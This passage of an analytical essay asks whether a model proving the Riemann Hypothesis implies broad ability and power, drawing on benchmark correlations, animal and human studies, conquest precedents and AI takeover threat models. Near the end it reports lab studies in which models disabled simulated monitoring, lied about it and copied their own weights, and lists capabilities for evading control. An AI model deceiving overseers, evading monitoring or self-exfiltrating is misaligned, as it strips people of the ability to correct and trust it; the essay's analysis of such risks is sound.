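best guess for the second test = correlation × score on the first test

Both scores are in standard deviations above the average. A model that scores three standard deviations above average on one test would have these predictions for another:

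| Correlation | Best guess | Share of models it would beat | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.27 | 61% | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 88% | −0.6 to 3.0 |
| 0.82 | 2.46 | 99% | 1.3 to 3.6 |

If the correlation between two tests were 0.4, a little below the average correlation for humans, about one in ten models that did very well on the first test would still score below average on the second. At 0.82, Krakauer's average for language models, this would be extremely unlikely. At 0.09, the correlation from the picture puzzles, the first result would be almost useless for predicting the second.

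These predictions compare models only with other models. A model that is 2.46 standard deviations above the average model at law may still be worse than a law student if most models are bad at law. The rule also doesn't show whether the model is good enough for a particular job.

A straight-line rule can also give impossible answers at the extremes. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average score on a test of school arithmetic was 18%, and a model three standard deviations above that would score 82%. The correlation with HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, was 0.58. The rule therefore predicts that this model will be 1.74 standard deviations above average on HellaSwag, a score of 109%. Even if the rule fits the middle of the data, it cannot hold all the way to the top. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis is much further outside the range of the data, because no model in these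 samples had done anything comparable.

The rule is also unreliable for tasks the researchers did not include. Nobody has measured how scores on these studies' benchmarks correlate with the ability to run a business for a year or calm an angry customer, so the benchmarks are weak evidence of either. Scores can diverge even on tests with similar aims, as Inkling 2 Small's did on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

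A correlation between two tests can change once developers start training for one of them. Suppose that, among ordinary models, those with good mathematics scores also tend to be good at law. A company then trains a mediocre model on nothing but competition problems until it gets top marks in mathematics. Based on the old correlation, we would expect the model to be excellent at law too, but that correlation came from models that were trained differently, and the company has done nothing to improve this one's legal ability.

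### The importance of training

Whether a single result predicts ability at other tasks therefore depends on how the system achieved it. Deep Blue's engineers built it for one game, so its victory was no evidence of ability at other tasks. A high mathematics score from a broadly trained language model is good evidence that it will do well on other written tests, because in such models those scores have nearly always risen together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule against generalising from one capacity to a system's overall ability is right for chess programs but too strict for written tests of language models.

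The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis falls between these cases. Claude is a language model with broad training, so the proof is better evidence of its other abilities than Deep Blue's victory was of Deep Blue's. But a computer can immediately check a formal proof written in Lean, just as it can determine who won a game of chess or Go. A developer can use such checks to train a model on an enormous number of attempts, much as AlphaZero learned from millions of wins and losses. There is no such automatic check for managing people or judging a legal dispute, so a model could become far better at mathematics than at other tasks.

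Wang's inference would be much stronger if the model that produced the proof had also improved at tasks Anthropic had not specially trained it for. If the model had improved only at mathematics, the proof would still be a historic achievement, but it would be weak evidence that the model could run a laboratory or a company.

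## Does greater intelligence bring greater power among animals and people?

Even if the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis showed that Claude had broad ability, Wang would still have to show that such ability leads to power. People usually defend this claim with examples: humans have more power than chimpanzees, clever people reach powerful positions, and advanced societies conquer others. What these examples prove depends partly on what "intelligence" means in each.

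### Intelligence defined as power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, a definition close to Legg and Hutter's. The other person replied that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

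If intelligence means power, then more intelligence brings more power by definition, and historical evidence can't confirm or refute the claim. If intelligence means skill at abstract problems, like those in an IQ test, the link is an empirical question and may turn out to be weak. Patel thinks it is weak among the most powerful people. He notes that physicists do not run the world and suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract skill than with height.

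The best reply is that the definition need not count a person's job as part of their intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula evaluates the same agent in many environments. Stalin could have people shot in Moscow because the police obeyed him, but in a foreign city where nobody knew him, he would have had only his own abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, uses "intelligence" similarly. Its *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defines intelligence as the kind of power that does not depend on physical strength or particular surroundings.

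This reply accounts for Stalin, but it also makes the link between intelligence and power an empirical question again. In the real world, people start with very different amounts of money, authority and help from others. Researchers would have to find out how much people's own abilities matter compared with those advantages.

Patel argues that companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

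### Two meanings in one argument

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that people who write about superintelligence confuse cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals in general. Landing on the Moon, for example, took rocket factories, a large budget and hundreds of thousands of workers as well as brilliant engineers. A machine could be better at engineering than any of those engineers and still be unable to reach the Moon. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), Vinding accepts that differences in IQ have real consequences, but he describes cognitive abilities as only one part of what lets people achieve their goals.

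The argument that machines could come to reason far better than people can be made without the word "intelligence". MIRI quotes a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that starts from programming ability, which avoids confusion by naming a specific skill. If people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build even better programmers, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with the programming. But this argument concludes only that a machine would reason extremely well, so it needs a further premise to show that the machine would be powerful.

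Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more formal charge. They reduce the standard argument for AI risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon discuss an argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. They think its two premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence like that of humans, but more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.

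They argue that AlphaGo, though already superhuman at Go, threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But they argue that a machine that can step back this far should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth the harm it would do. They find it arbitrary to imagine a system that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but cannot think that it is better to keep a promise than to break it.

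The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could consider whether to keep a promise, but it would judge the question by its existing goal. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one. An exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal. Häggström leaves part of the dispute open, because there might be objective moral facts that such a machine would discover.

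Häggström is right that someone can understand a moral rule without following it, as a con man understands honesty. But his reply on the question of power relies on a definition. He says that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what the AI needs to reach its goal, because instrumental intelligence means being good at achieving goals. That is true, but it does not show that a machine with superb reasoning would have enough instrumental intelligence, in this sense, to overcome the people who wanted to stop it.

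### Do humans dominate because they are cleverer?

The most common evidence for a link between intelligence and power is Bostrom's argument that humans dominate other animals because of their brains. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to his 2014 book, he adds that the human advantage is only slight, so a much larger one might bring extreme power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and argue that humanity's special power comes from doing this in so many areas. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but people build both, as well as rockets. Yudkowsky had also used the comparison with chimpanzees in 2017 to answer Chollet's doubts about rapidly self-improving AI. According to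 *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay about the analogy, it is compelling at first sight because humans control the future of chimpanzees, but not the reverse.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom picked one step in evolution and ignored the others. Davis points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, and that this earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asks whether it might be more like what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs thousands of times as much as a mouse's, but elephants do not control what mice do.

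MIRI replies that machines could have advantages much larger than an elephant's over a mouse. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis said that extra speed only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI answers that saving time is the worry, because someone who arrived a thousand years in the past with modern knowledge and technology might well become dominant. It accepts that speed would help less if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, which takes years to build however fast its designer thinks.

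This argument about fast machines is serious, but it no longer relies on animals. Davis's objection to the animal evidence still holds. Only one species has ever dominated the others, and a single case cannot show how power increases with intelligence. Davis also notes that we have no useful measure of intelligence across species. If we go by common impressions, the relation looks weak, because elephants, dolphins and crows are among the cleverest animals and none dominates its surroundings.

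Bostrom could reply that intelligence brings little power below a threshold that only humans have crossed. That fits the facts, but it leaves open which ability made the difference.

### Apes, toddlers and culture

Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for that ability in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests involved physical objects, such as finding a reward after someone moved its container or telling which of two plates held more. Others involved social skills, such as following a person's gaze or copying the solution to a problem.

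| | Physical tests correct | Social tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Toddlers had a large lead over apes only on the social tests. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, even toddlers might be expected to lead on both kinds of test. The researchers concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which later help them become better at everything else.

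Critics object that the testers were always human, which could exaggerate the gap on social tests because the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. Toddlers are also far from their adult abilities, so the equal scores on physical tests do not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason about objects equally well.

Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, seemed to show that apes can be better than people at some mental tasks. In the best-known test, which Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals flashed on a screen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for only a fifth of a second, he was right about 80% of the time, while university students were right about 40% of the time.

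Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, states on the basis of such results that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. But Ayumu had practised with numerals for a long time and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. The test therefore does not show that Ayumu's memory is better than ours, though it is still remarkable for an animal with a brain about a third the size of a human's.

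Chimpanzees may be able to match people at a memory task, but they have never built a boat. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the difference to cumulative culture. People learn techniques from earlier generations, improve them a little and pass them on, so a group ends up with tools and methods no member could have invented alone.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but they did not prepare it properly to remove its harmful effects, and both men wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge.

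The dates also support Henrich. Human brains have been about their present size for well over 100,000 years, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago and steam power about 300 years ago. Brain growth therefore cannot explain the enormous increase in human power since the Stone Age. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, compares a Stone Age genius called Alice with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean.

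However, culture itself depends on intelligence, because only some brains can take part in it. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home as if she were their child. She had access to much of what a human child would have learned, but after years of training she could say only about four words. So human dominance required a difference in brains, even though most of the power came much later and from many brains together.

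Henrich's account can be used on either side of the argument about AI. Vinding thinks it makes the comparison with chimpanzees misleading, because humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, and nobody can take that step twice. A more intelligent machine could improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He is right that the step was unique, but one group can dominate another without taking such a step. The Spanish conquered the Aztecs even though both had language and advanced crafts.

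Grace also argues that if human power comes mostly from sharing knowledge, an AI only as clever as one person should not be able to do much more than Alice could. But unlike Alice, today's language models learn from a large part of what humanity has written down. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at working together, though some of that knowledge exists only in habits, factories and personal contact. She concludes that the usual story about individual intelligence is wrong, but that AI may be at least as likely to outperform humans under the corrected one.

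### Do clever people gain more power?

Comparisons among people avoid some of these difficulties, because people are all one species and there are millions of them. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004). Some studies measured who became a leader, and others measured how well leaders did. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for the fact that leaders tend to be a selected group.

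A correlation of 0.27 means that intelligence accounts for about 7% of the differences in leadership. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the better leader about 59% of the time. The other 93% of the differences must come from other factors, such as personality, ambition, family connections, experience and luck.

For decades nearly every young man in Sweden took an intelligence test for military service at about 18, so researchers can compare the scores with what the men did later. Because the test came first, later success cannot have raised the scores.

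Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used these records in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Politicians scored higher than both the population they represented and their own brothers, so family background cannot fully explain their higher scores. Men in higher offices scored higher, but even members of parliament averaged less than one standard deviation above the mean. Grace describes such results as a slightly shifted curve.

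The chief executives of large companies are a little further above average. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied about a million men in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114, and in the top 5% for cognitive ability, personality and height combined. But for every such chief executive, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of these traits and never ran a large company. The traits seem to help a man become a candidate but do little to explain which candidate gets the job.

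Patel's observation about physicists and presidents is therefore less decisive than it looks. If power follows a bell curve and correlates with intelligence at 0.27, the one person in a million with the most power would have an expected IQ of only about 119, even though intelligence helps people gain power. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 136. In either case, the most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent. As one reader replied to Patel, nobody with an IQ of 70 is likely to become president, so intelligence can matter a great deal without determining who wins.

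If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.27, the most intelligent person in a million would on average have more power than only about 90% of people, which is roughly the position of a senior manager.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of greater intelligence levels off. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. In a 2017 study of 379 managers, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton found that colleagues gave the best leadership ratings to those with an IQ of about 120 and lower ratings to those above it, perhaps because very clever managers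 are harder for other people to follow.

But the Swedish study measured how clever high earners are, which doesn't show whether a clever person would earn more by being cleverer still. Many of the cleverest men might, for example, choose research over banking. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris followed more than 48,000 people in four British and American studies and found no point at which higher ability stopped being useful. Greater intelligence probably keeps helping at high levels, but only modestly. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn between about $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but too little to give anyone control of a government.

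People who think intelligence brings power sometimes reply that humans are too alike in intelligence for it to make much difference among them, but that it might matter more for a machine far outside the human range. Grace and Vinding doubt that the human range is so narrow. They point out that computers took about four decades to go from beating chess novices in the 1950s to beating Kasparov in 1997. However, a chess novice and a champion differ mainly in how much they have practised, so the example does not show how much they differ in intelligence. The studies of leaders cannot settle whether a far more intelligent machine would gain power, since none of the people in them had an IQ of 300, thought a million times faster than their colleagues or could make a thousand copies of themselves.

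### Clever societies

Patel thinks the gains from intelligence appear mostly at the level of societies. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like him, and Patel says this helped it build a global empire. Inventors keep only a small part of the benefit from their inventions, and the rest goes to factory owners, customers and governments.

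Patel supports this by citing the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income but a country's average IQ is strongly related to its wealth. On this view, people with higher scores save more, cooperate more easily and make their neighbours more productive.

Many national IQ figures come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn and his colleagues, which critics have attacked for relying on small and unrepresentative samples, sometimes of children or of people who had little experience of such tests. It is also unclear whether higher IQ makes countries richer or greater wealth raises IQ scores, because wealth pays for schools, food and health care, which all improve test results. The Flynn effect shows that a country's scores can rise quickly without genetic change. Jones may be right that intelligence has wide social benefits, but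 a correlation between national income and poor IQ data cannot establish how large those benefits are.

Trevithick's example does not depend on those figures, and other cases support it. Grace points out that the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, and that the work was not quick even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to make better weapons than a whole society can.

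Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink all of humanity. A reader replied that this distinction gives little comfort, since a developer can run thousands of copies of the same AI, and they might work together more closely than people do. If the power of intelligence comes from groups, the number of copies and how well they cooperate may matter more than how clever each one is.

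### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History has cases in which a small group took control of a much larger one. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, used some of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020):

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he had destroyed the capital of the Aztec Empire.
- Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.
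- Afonso de Albuquerque seized the ports of Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511 with a small fleet and one or two thousand men.

Kokotajlo argues that none of the invaders had an overwhelming advantage. Their ships and weapons were better but did not make them invincible, and their enemies knew the country and had many times more soldiers. The invaders also had experience of earlier conquests and were skilled at exploiting divisions among the people they met. Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés's method of taking the ruler hostage. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over a large part of the world with only a modest lead in technology and cunning.

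The most obvious objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor who had just driven the Spanish out of the capital. In Peru, before Pizarro attacked, an epidemic had probably killed an emperor, and a civil war over the succession followed. Kokotajlo answers that disease gave Afonso no such help, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. This is a good answer for Afonso, but he also achieved less. He held ports that his ships could supply and defend but did not conquer the great states inland, and he lost Goa within months of first taking it and had to recapture it.

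The number of local allies is an even bigger problem for the comparison. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés in the final siege, many of them eager to destroy an empire that had made them pay tribute. Most of the men on the winning side were from Mexico, so it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated the Aztecs. Kokotajlo can reply that recruiting allies is the sort of skill that worries him, since an AI might also gain power by helping some people against others. But recruiting allies worked for Cortés because the Aztecs had so many enemies.

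These cases are also the successes, so they make conquest look easier than it was. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés. He died on the expedition, and only four of the men who marched inland reached Mexico, eight years later.

Pizarro and Cortés were not necessarily more intelligent than the people they defeated. Pizarro could not read or write. His steel, horses and ships came from centuries of other people's work, so his victory is better evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge than of individual intelligence. The Spanish king could still overrule both conquerors. Spanish rivals killed Pizarro in 1541, and Cortés spent his last years in Spain petitioning the crown for rewards he believed it owed him.

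## Does gaining control over others require breadth?

Cortés needed more than better weapons to conquer Mexico. He had to get his men across the sea, feed them, stop them from deserting, find out who hated the Aztecs and persuade those people to fight beside him. He needed Malintzin, a Nahua woman, to translate when he talked to them. Failure at any of these tasks might have ended his expedition the way Narváez's ended in Florida.

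Some researchers conclude that an AI system with uneven abilities could not take control of people, however good it was at its best tasks, because taking control requires many abilities at once and keeping it means facing opponents who look for the weakest of them. For example, attackers beat the Go program KataGo by steering games into positions it misjudged. Similarly, a government could lie to a system that was excellent at strategy but easy to fool, instead of having to out-plan it.

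### How far can one strength make up for weaknesses?

The generalised mean, which Fourati used to score breadth, shows how much a system's score depends on whether strengths can offset weaknesses. Suppose control requires five abilities: breaking into computers, planning, persuasion, managing money and coping with surprises. A capable human scores 1 on each, while a system scores 10 at breaking into computers and 0.5 on the other four. The table shows the system's overall score, and what it would be if its strong ability improved a hundredfold or if its weak ones rose to the human level.

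| How weaknesses count | 10 and four 0.5s | 1,000 and four 0.5s | 10 and four 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths offset them fully (ordinary average) | 2.4 | 200.4 | 2.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.91 | 2.29 | 1.58 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| The weakest ability decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The original system is more than twice as good as a human by the ordinary average, but worse than a human by every other measure. On the harmonic mean, no improvement at breaking into computers could raise its score above 0.625, while average human skill at the other four tasks would almost double its score. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure ten times the human level of persuasion.

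In some real contests, strengths can offset weaknesses. A decathlete can make up for a poor shot put with a fast sprint, because the points from all the events are added together. Weaknesses matter even less in research, where a mathematician who fails at 99 problems may become famous for solving the hundredth.

The harmonic mean fits work that people do in stages. If each of the five tasks takes a human one day, the whole job takes five days. The system needs a tenth of a day for the computer task and two days for each of the others, so it takes 8.1 days and works at 0.62 times the human speed. Keeping a secret is closer to the last row, because better forged documents won't make a spy safer if he gives himself away by talking in his sleep.

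The economist Michael Kremer described work in which one mistake can ruin everything in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simplified version of his model, each worker does one task with a quality, q, between 0 and 1, and the qualities multiply:

expected value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × the value if every task goes perfectly

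Suppose a team's output is the product of its workers' scores, where 1 is a perfect score. Five workers who each score 0.8 produce 33% of the full value, while one perfect worker and four who score 0.5 produce only 6%. Multiplying the scores ranks teams in the same order as the geometric mean, but here no score can exceed 1, so ability beyond what one task requires can't make up for failure at another.

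Kremer's model also implies that a system with a single remaining weakness could look harmless until shortly before it became capable of the whole job. A system with four perfect abilities and one at 0.1 produces 10% of the full value. If that last ability rises to 0.9, the system produces 90%.

Control over people combines several of these contests. An intruder needs only one way into a computer network, but a ruler has to prevent every revolt that could succeed. A ruler's weakest ability matters more when opponents can choose where to attack, but only if they can exploit that weakness. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The family stayed in power despite bad economic management because it kept the loyalty of the army and the police. Control may therefore require breadth across the areas where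 opponents can exploit a weakness, but not competence at everything.

### What would an AI need?

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the most extreme outcome in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report of May 2025. Its researchers left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes their three scenarios in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

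- **Nuclear war.** Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
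- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but an AI would have to get factories to produce it without international monitors noticing.

In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction and control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and it would have to keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. According to The Sociable, the team judged that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but that it could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so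 and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

A list of requirements is reassuring only if they are hard to meet together. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the four, it would have about a 6% chance of meeting them all. But three of the requirements are abilities that might all come from the same general improvement in planning and dealing with people. If so, an AI with one of these abilities would tend to have the others, and the chance of having all three would be much closer to the chance of having one.

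Extinction is also a different goal from control, and in some ways a harder one. A ruler does not have to find every isolated village, and can leave people alive to run the power stations. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, treats loss of control as the earlier step. In the discussion of the reply, a defender argues that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as has happened in many genocides, and that an AI in this position would not need to hurry. This is a fair criticism of how RAND framed the problem, but it does not explain how the AI would get control.

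The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February, deals with that question more directly. It examines scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. It lists seven relevant capabilities:

- acting autonomously, which includes making plans, using tools and overcoming obstacles
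- deceiving people
- working out what people believe and want
- situational awareness, or using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it
- evading or disabling monitoring
- persuading people
- copying itself to other computers and adapting to them

Experts disagree on which combination of these seven abilities would be enough, and at what level. Capability alone would not be enough, because the system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against human control, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. The list does not include skill at mathematics or science. A model that proved the Riemann Hypothesis would have shown great reasoning ability without showing that it had any of the seven.

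The report's evidence comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some of them disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, and those that misbehaved usually made basic mistakes or got caught. The report concluded that the systems of the time could not combine several of these capabilities over long periods in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that some of the capabilities needed to evade human control are improving.

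In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether each measured the intended property, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. The researchers rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of eight properties, including strategic deception, persuasion and self-preservation. They rated autonomous replication "speculative", because two studies conflicted, and situational awareness "weakly implausible".

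That last rating seems to contradict the safety report, which finds that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably. Part of the difference comes from how researchers test for it. A model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorised the answers, and Uuk and colleagues give this possibility a lot of weight. They also cover only models available up to mid-2025. Their ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not probability.

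Both reviews assessed each property separately, which is their most important gap for the argument about breadth. A system might deceive people in one experiment and copy itself in another, yet be unable to do both in the same week while somebody was trying to stop it. The reviews also concentrate on systems that actively resist control rather than systems that people hand power to.

### Long plans

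Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, doubt that AI would have much of an advantage at the long-term planning that control requires. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they accept that AI will far exceed people at tasks with short-term goals, such as writing software. But they argue that extra thinking brings diminishing returns when steering a company or a country for ten years, because so much of what happens is unpredictable. Human leaders can also use AI systems for the short-term tasks, so an AI with long-term aims of its own would be competing against people who had AI assistance.

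Training also favours short tasks, because a developer can check in seconds whether a program runs but must wait ten years to learn whether a ten-year plan worked. Grace adds that people rarely plan a century ahead, so there may be little commercial reason to build systems that do. A system whose only goal was to win its current timed chess game would have no reason to spend that time gathering resources.

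One reply is that gaining power may not require a long plan. Napoleon could not have known at Toulon in 1793 that he would be emperor eleven years later. He won the contest in front of him and used what he gained in the next one. A system that kept winning short contests might gather money and allies in the same way, provided that something kept it working toward the same end. Another reply is that the leaders in Barak and Edelman's argument are safe only if their AI assistants are loyal. If a system is much better than a president at every short task and she can't check its advice, she may be carrying out its plan instead of her own.

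### Power without superintelligence

The best-known sceptical account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan made the case again in October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, arguing that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a guide.

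*AI as Normal Technology* attributes human power to tools instead of raw intelligence, which resembles Henrich's argument about inherited knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate a system's capability from its power and want people to limit the power. A company can limit an AI agent's power without being more intelligent than the agent. For example, it can give the agent access only to the files it needs, record its actions and build in a circuit breaker that stops it when something looks wrong.

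*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can use other tools, and it can do more with a bank account and a web browser than without them. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would work against such an agent only as long as companies kept using them, and companies have a reason to relax them, since an assistant that has to ask permission for every payment is less useful.

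Narayanan and Kapoor also consider games a misleading guide. Computers beat people at chess by a huge margin because the rules never change and fast calculation matters so much. They argue that most real work is limited by chance or by knowledge that has to come from experience or experiments, so faster thinking helps much less. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple software to help them.

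### People with tools, and whom they trust

Grace thinks comparisons with unaided humans are out of date, because an AI system's opponents would have AI too. A system that makes pictures would be far faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used an image generator. She accepts that an autonomous system might keep some advantages. Every part of its work could take account of the final goal, and it would waste no time passing work between a person and a program. Saving this time matters most for quick, frequent decisions. Someone who can multiply in their head will do so more often in a supermarket than someone with a calculator, but will not necessarily choose a better mortgage.

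Chess again gives a reason not to assume that a person with a tool will always keep up with the tool alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Human judgement still added something to the machine's calculations then. Today's engines are so strong that a human partner adds little and may make the play worse. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about games, the same need not happen in business or politics.

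Grace also points out that AI systems are hard to trust. An employer who cannot tell what a system's aims are may prefer a slightly less capable person, and money the system earns normally goes to its owner. Lack of trust is a serious handicap for anything that needs allies, but it may not last, because people tend to trust whatever has served them well so far. A deceptive system could behave well until it had enough access, which is one reason the safety report includes deception among its seven capabilities.

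Grace suggests that the usual argument for AI risk proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet people have mostly kept them under control. She mentions the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them. An employee can refuse an order or go to a newspaper. If AI systems replaced most of the employees, this restraint would weaken, and the comparison with today's corporations would be less reassuring.

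### How much room is there above people?

Grace calls the room for improvement above the human level "headroom", and notes that it varies between tasks. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always leads to a draw. Designers could keep improving the fork, but existing forks already provide most of the benefit any fork could. In a contest, an AI may be able to beat people without producing anything more. For example, a brilliant AI prosecutor might face a brilliant AI defence lawyer, and their advantages might cancel out.

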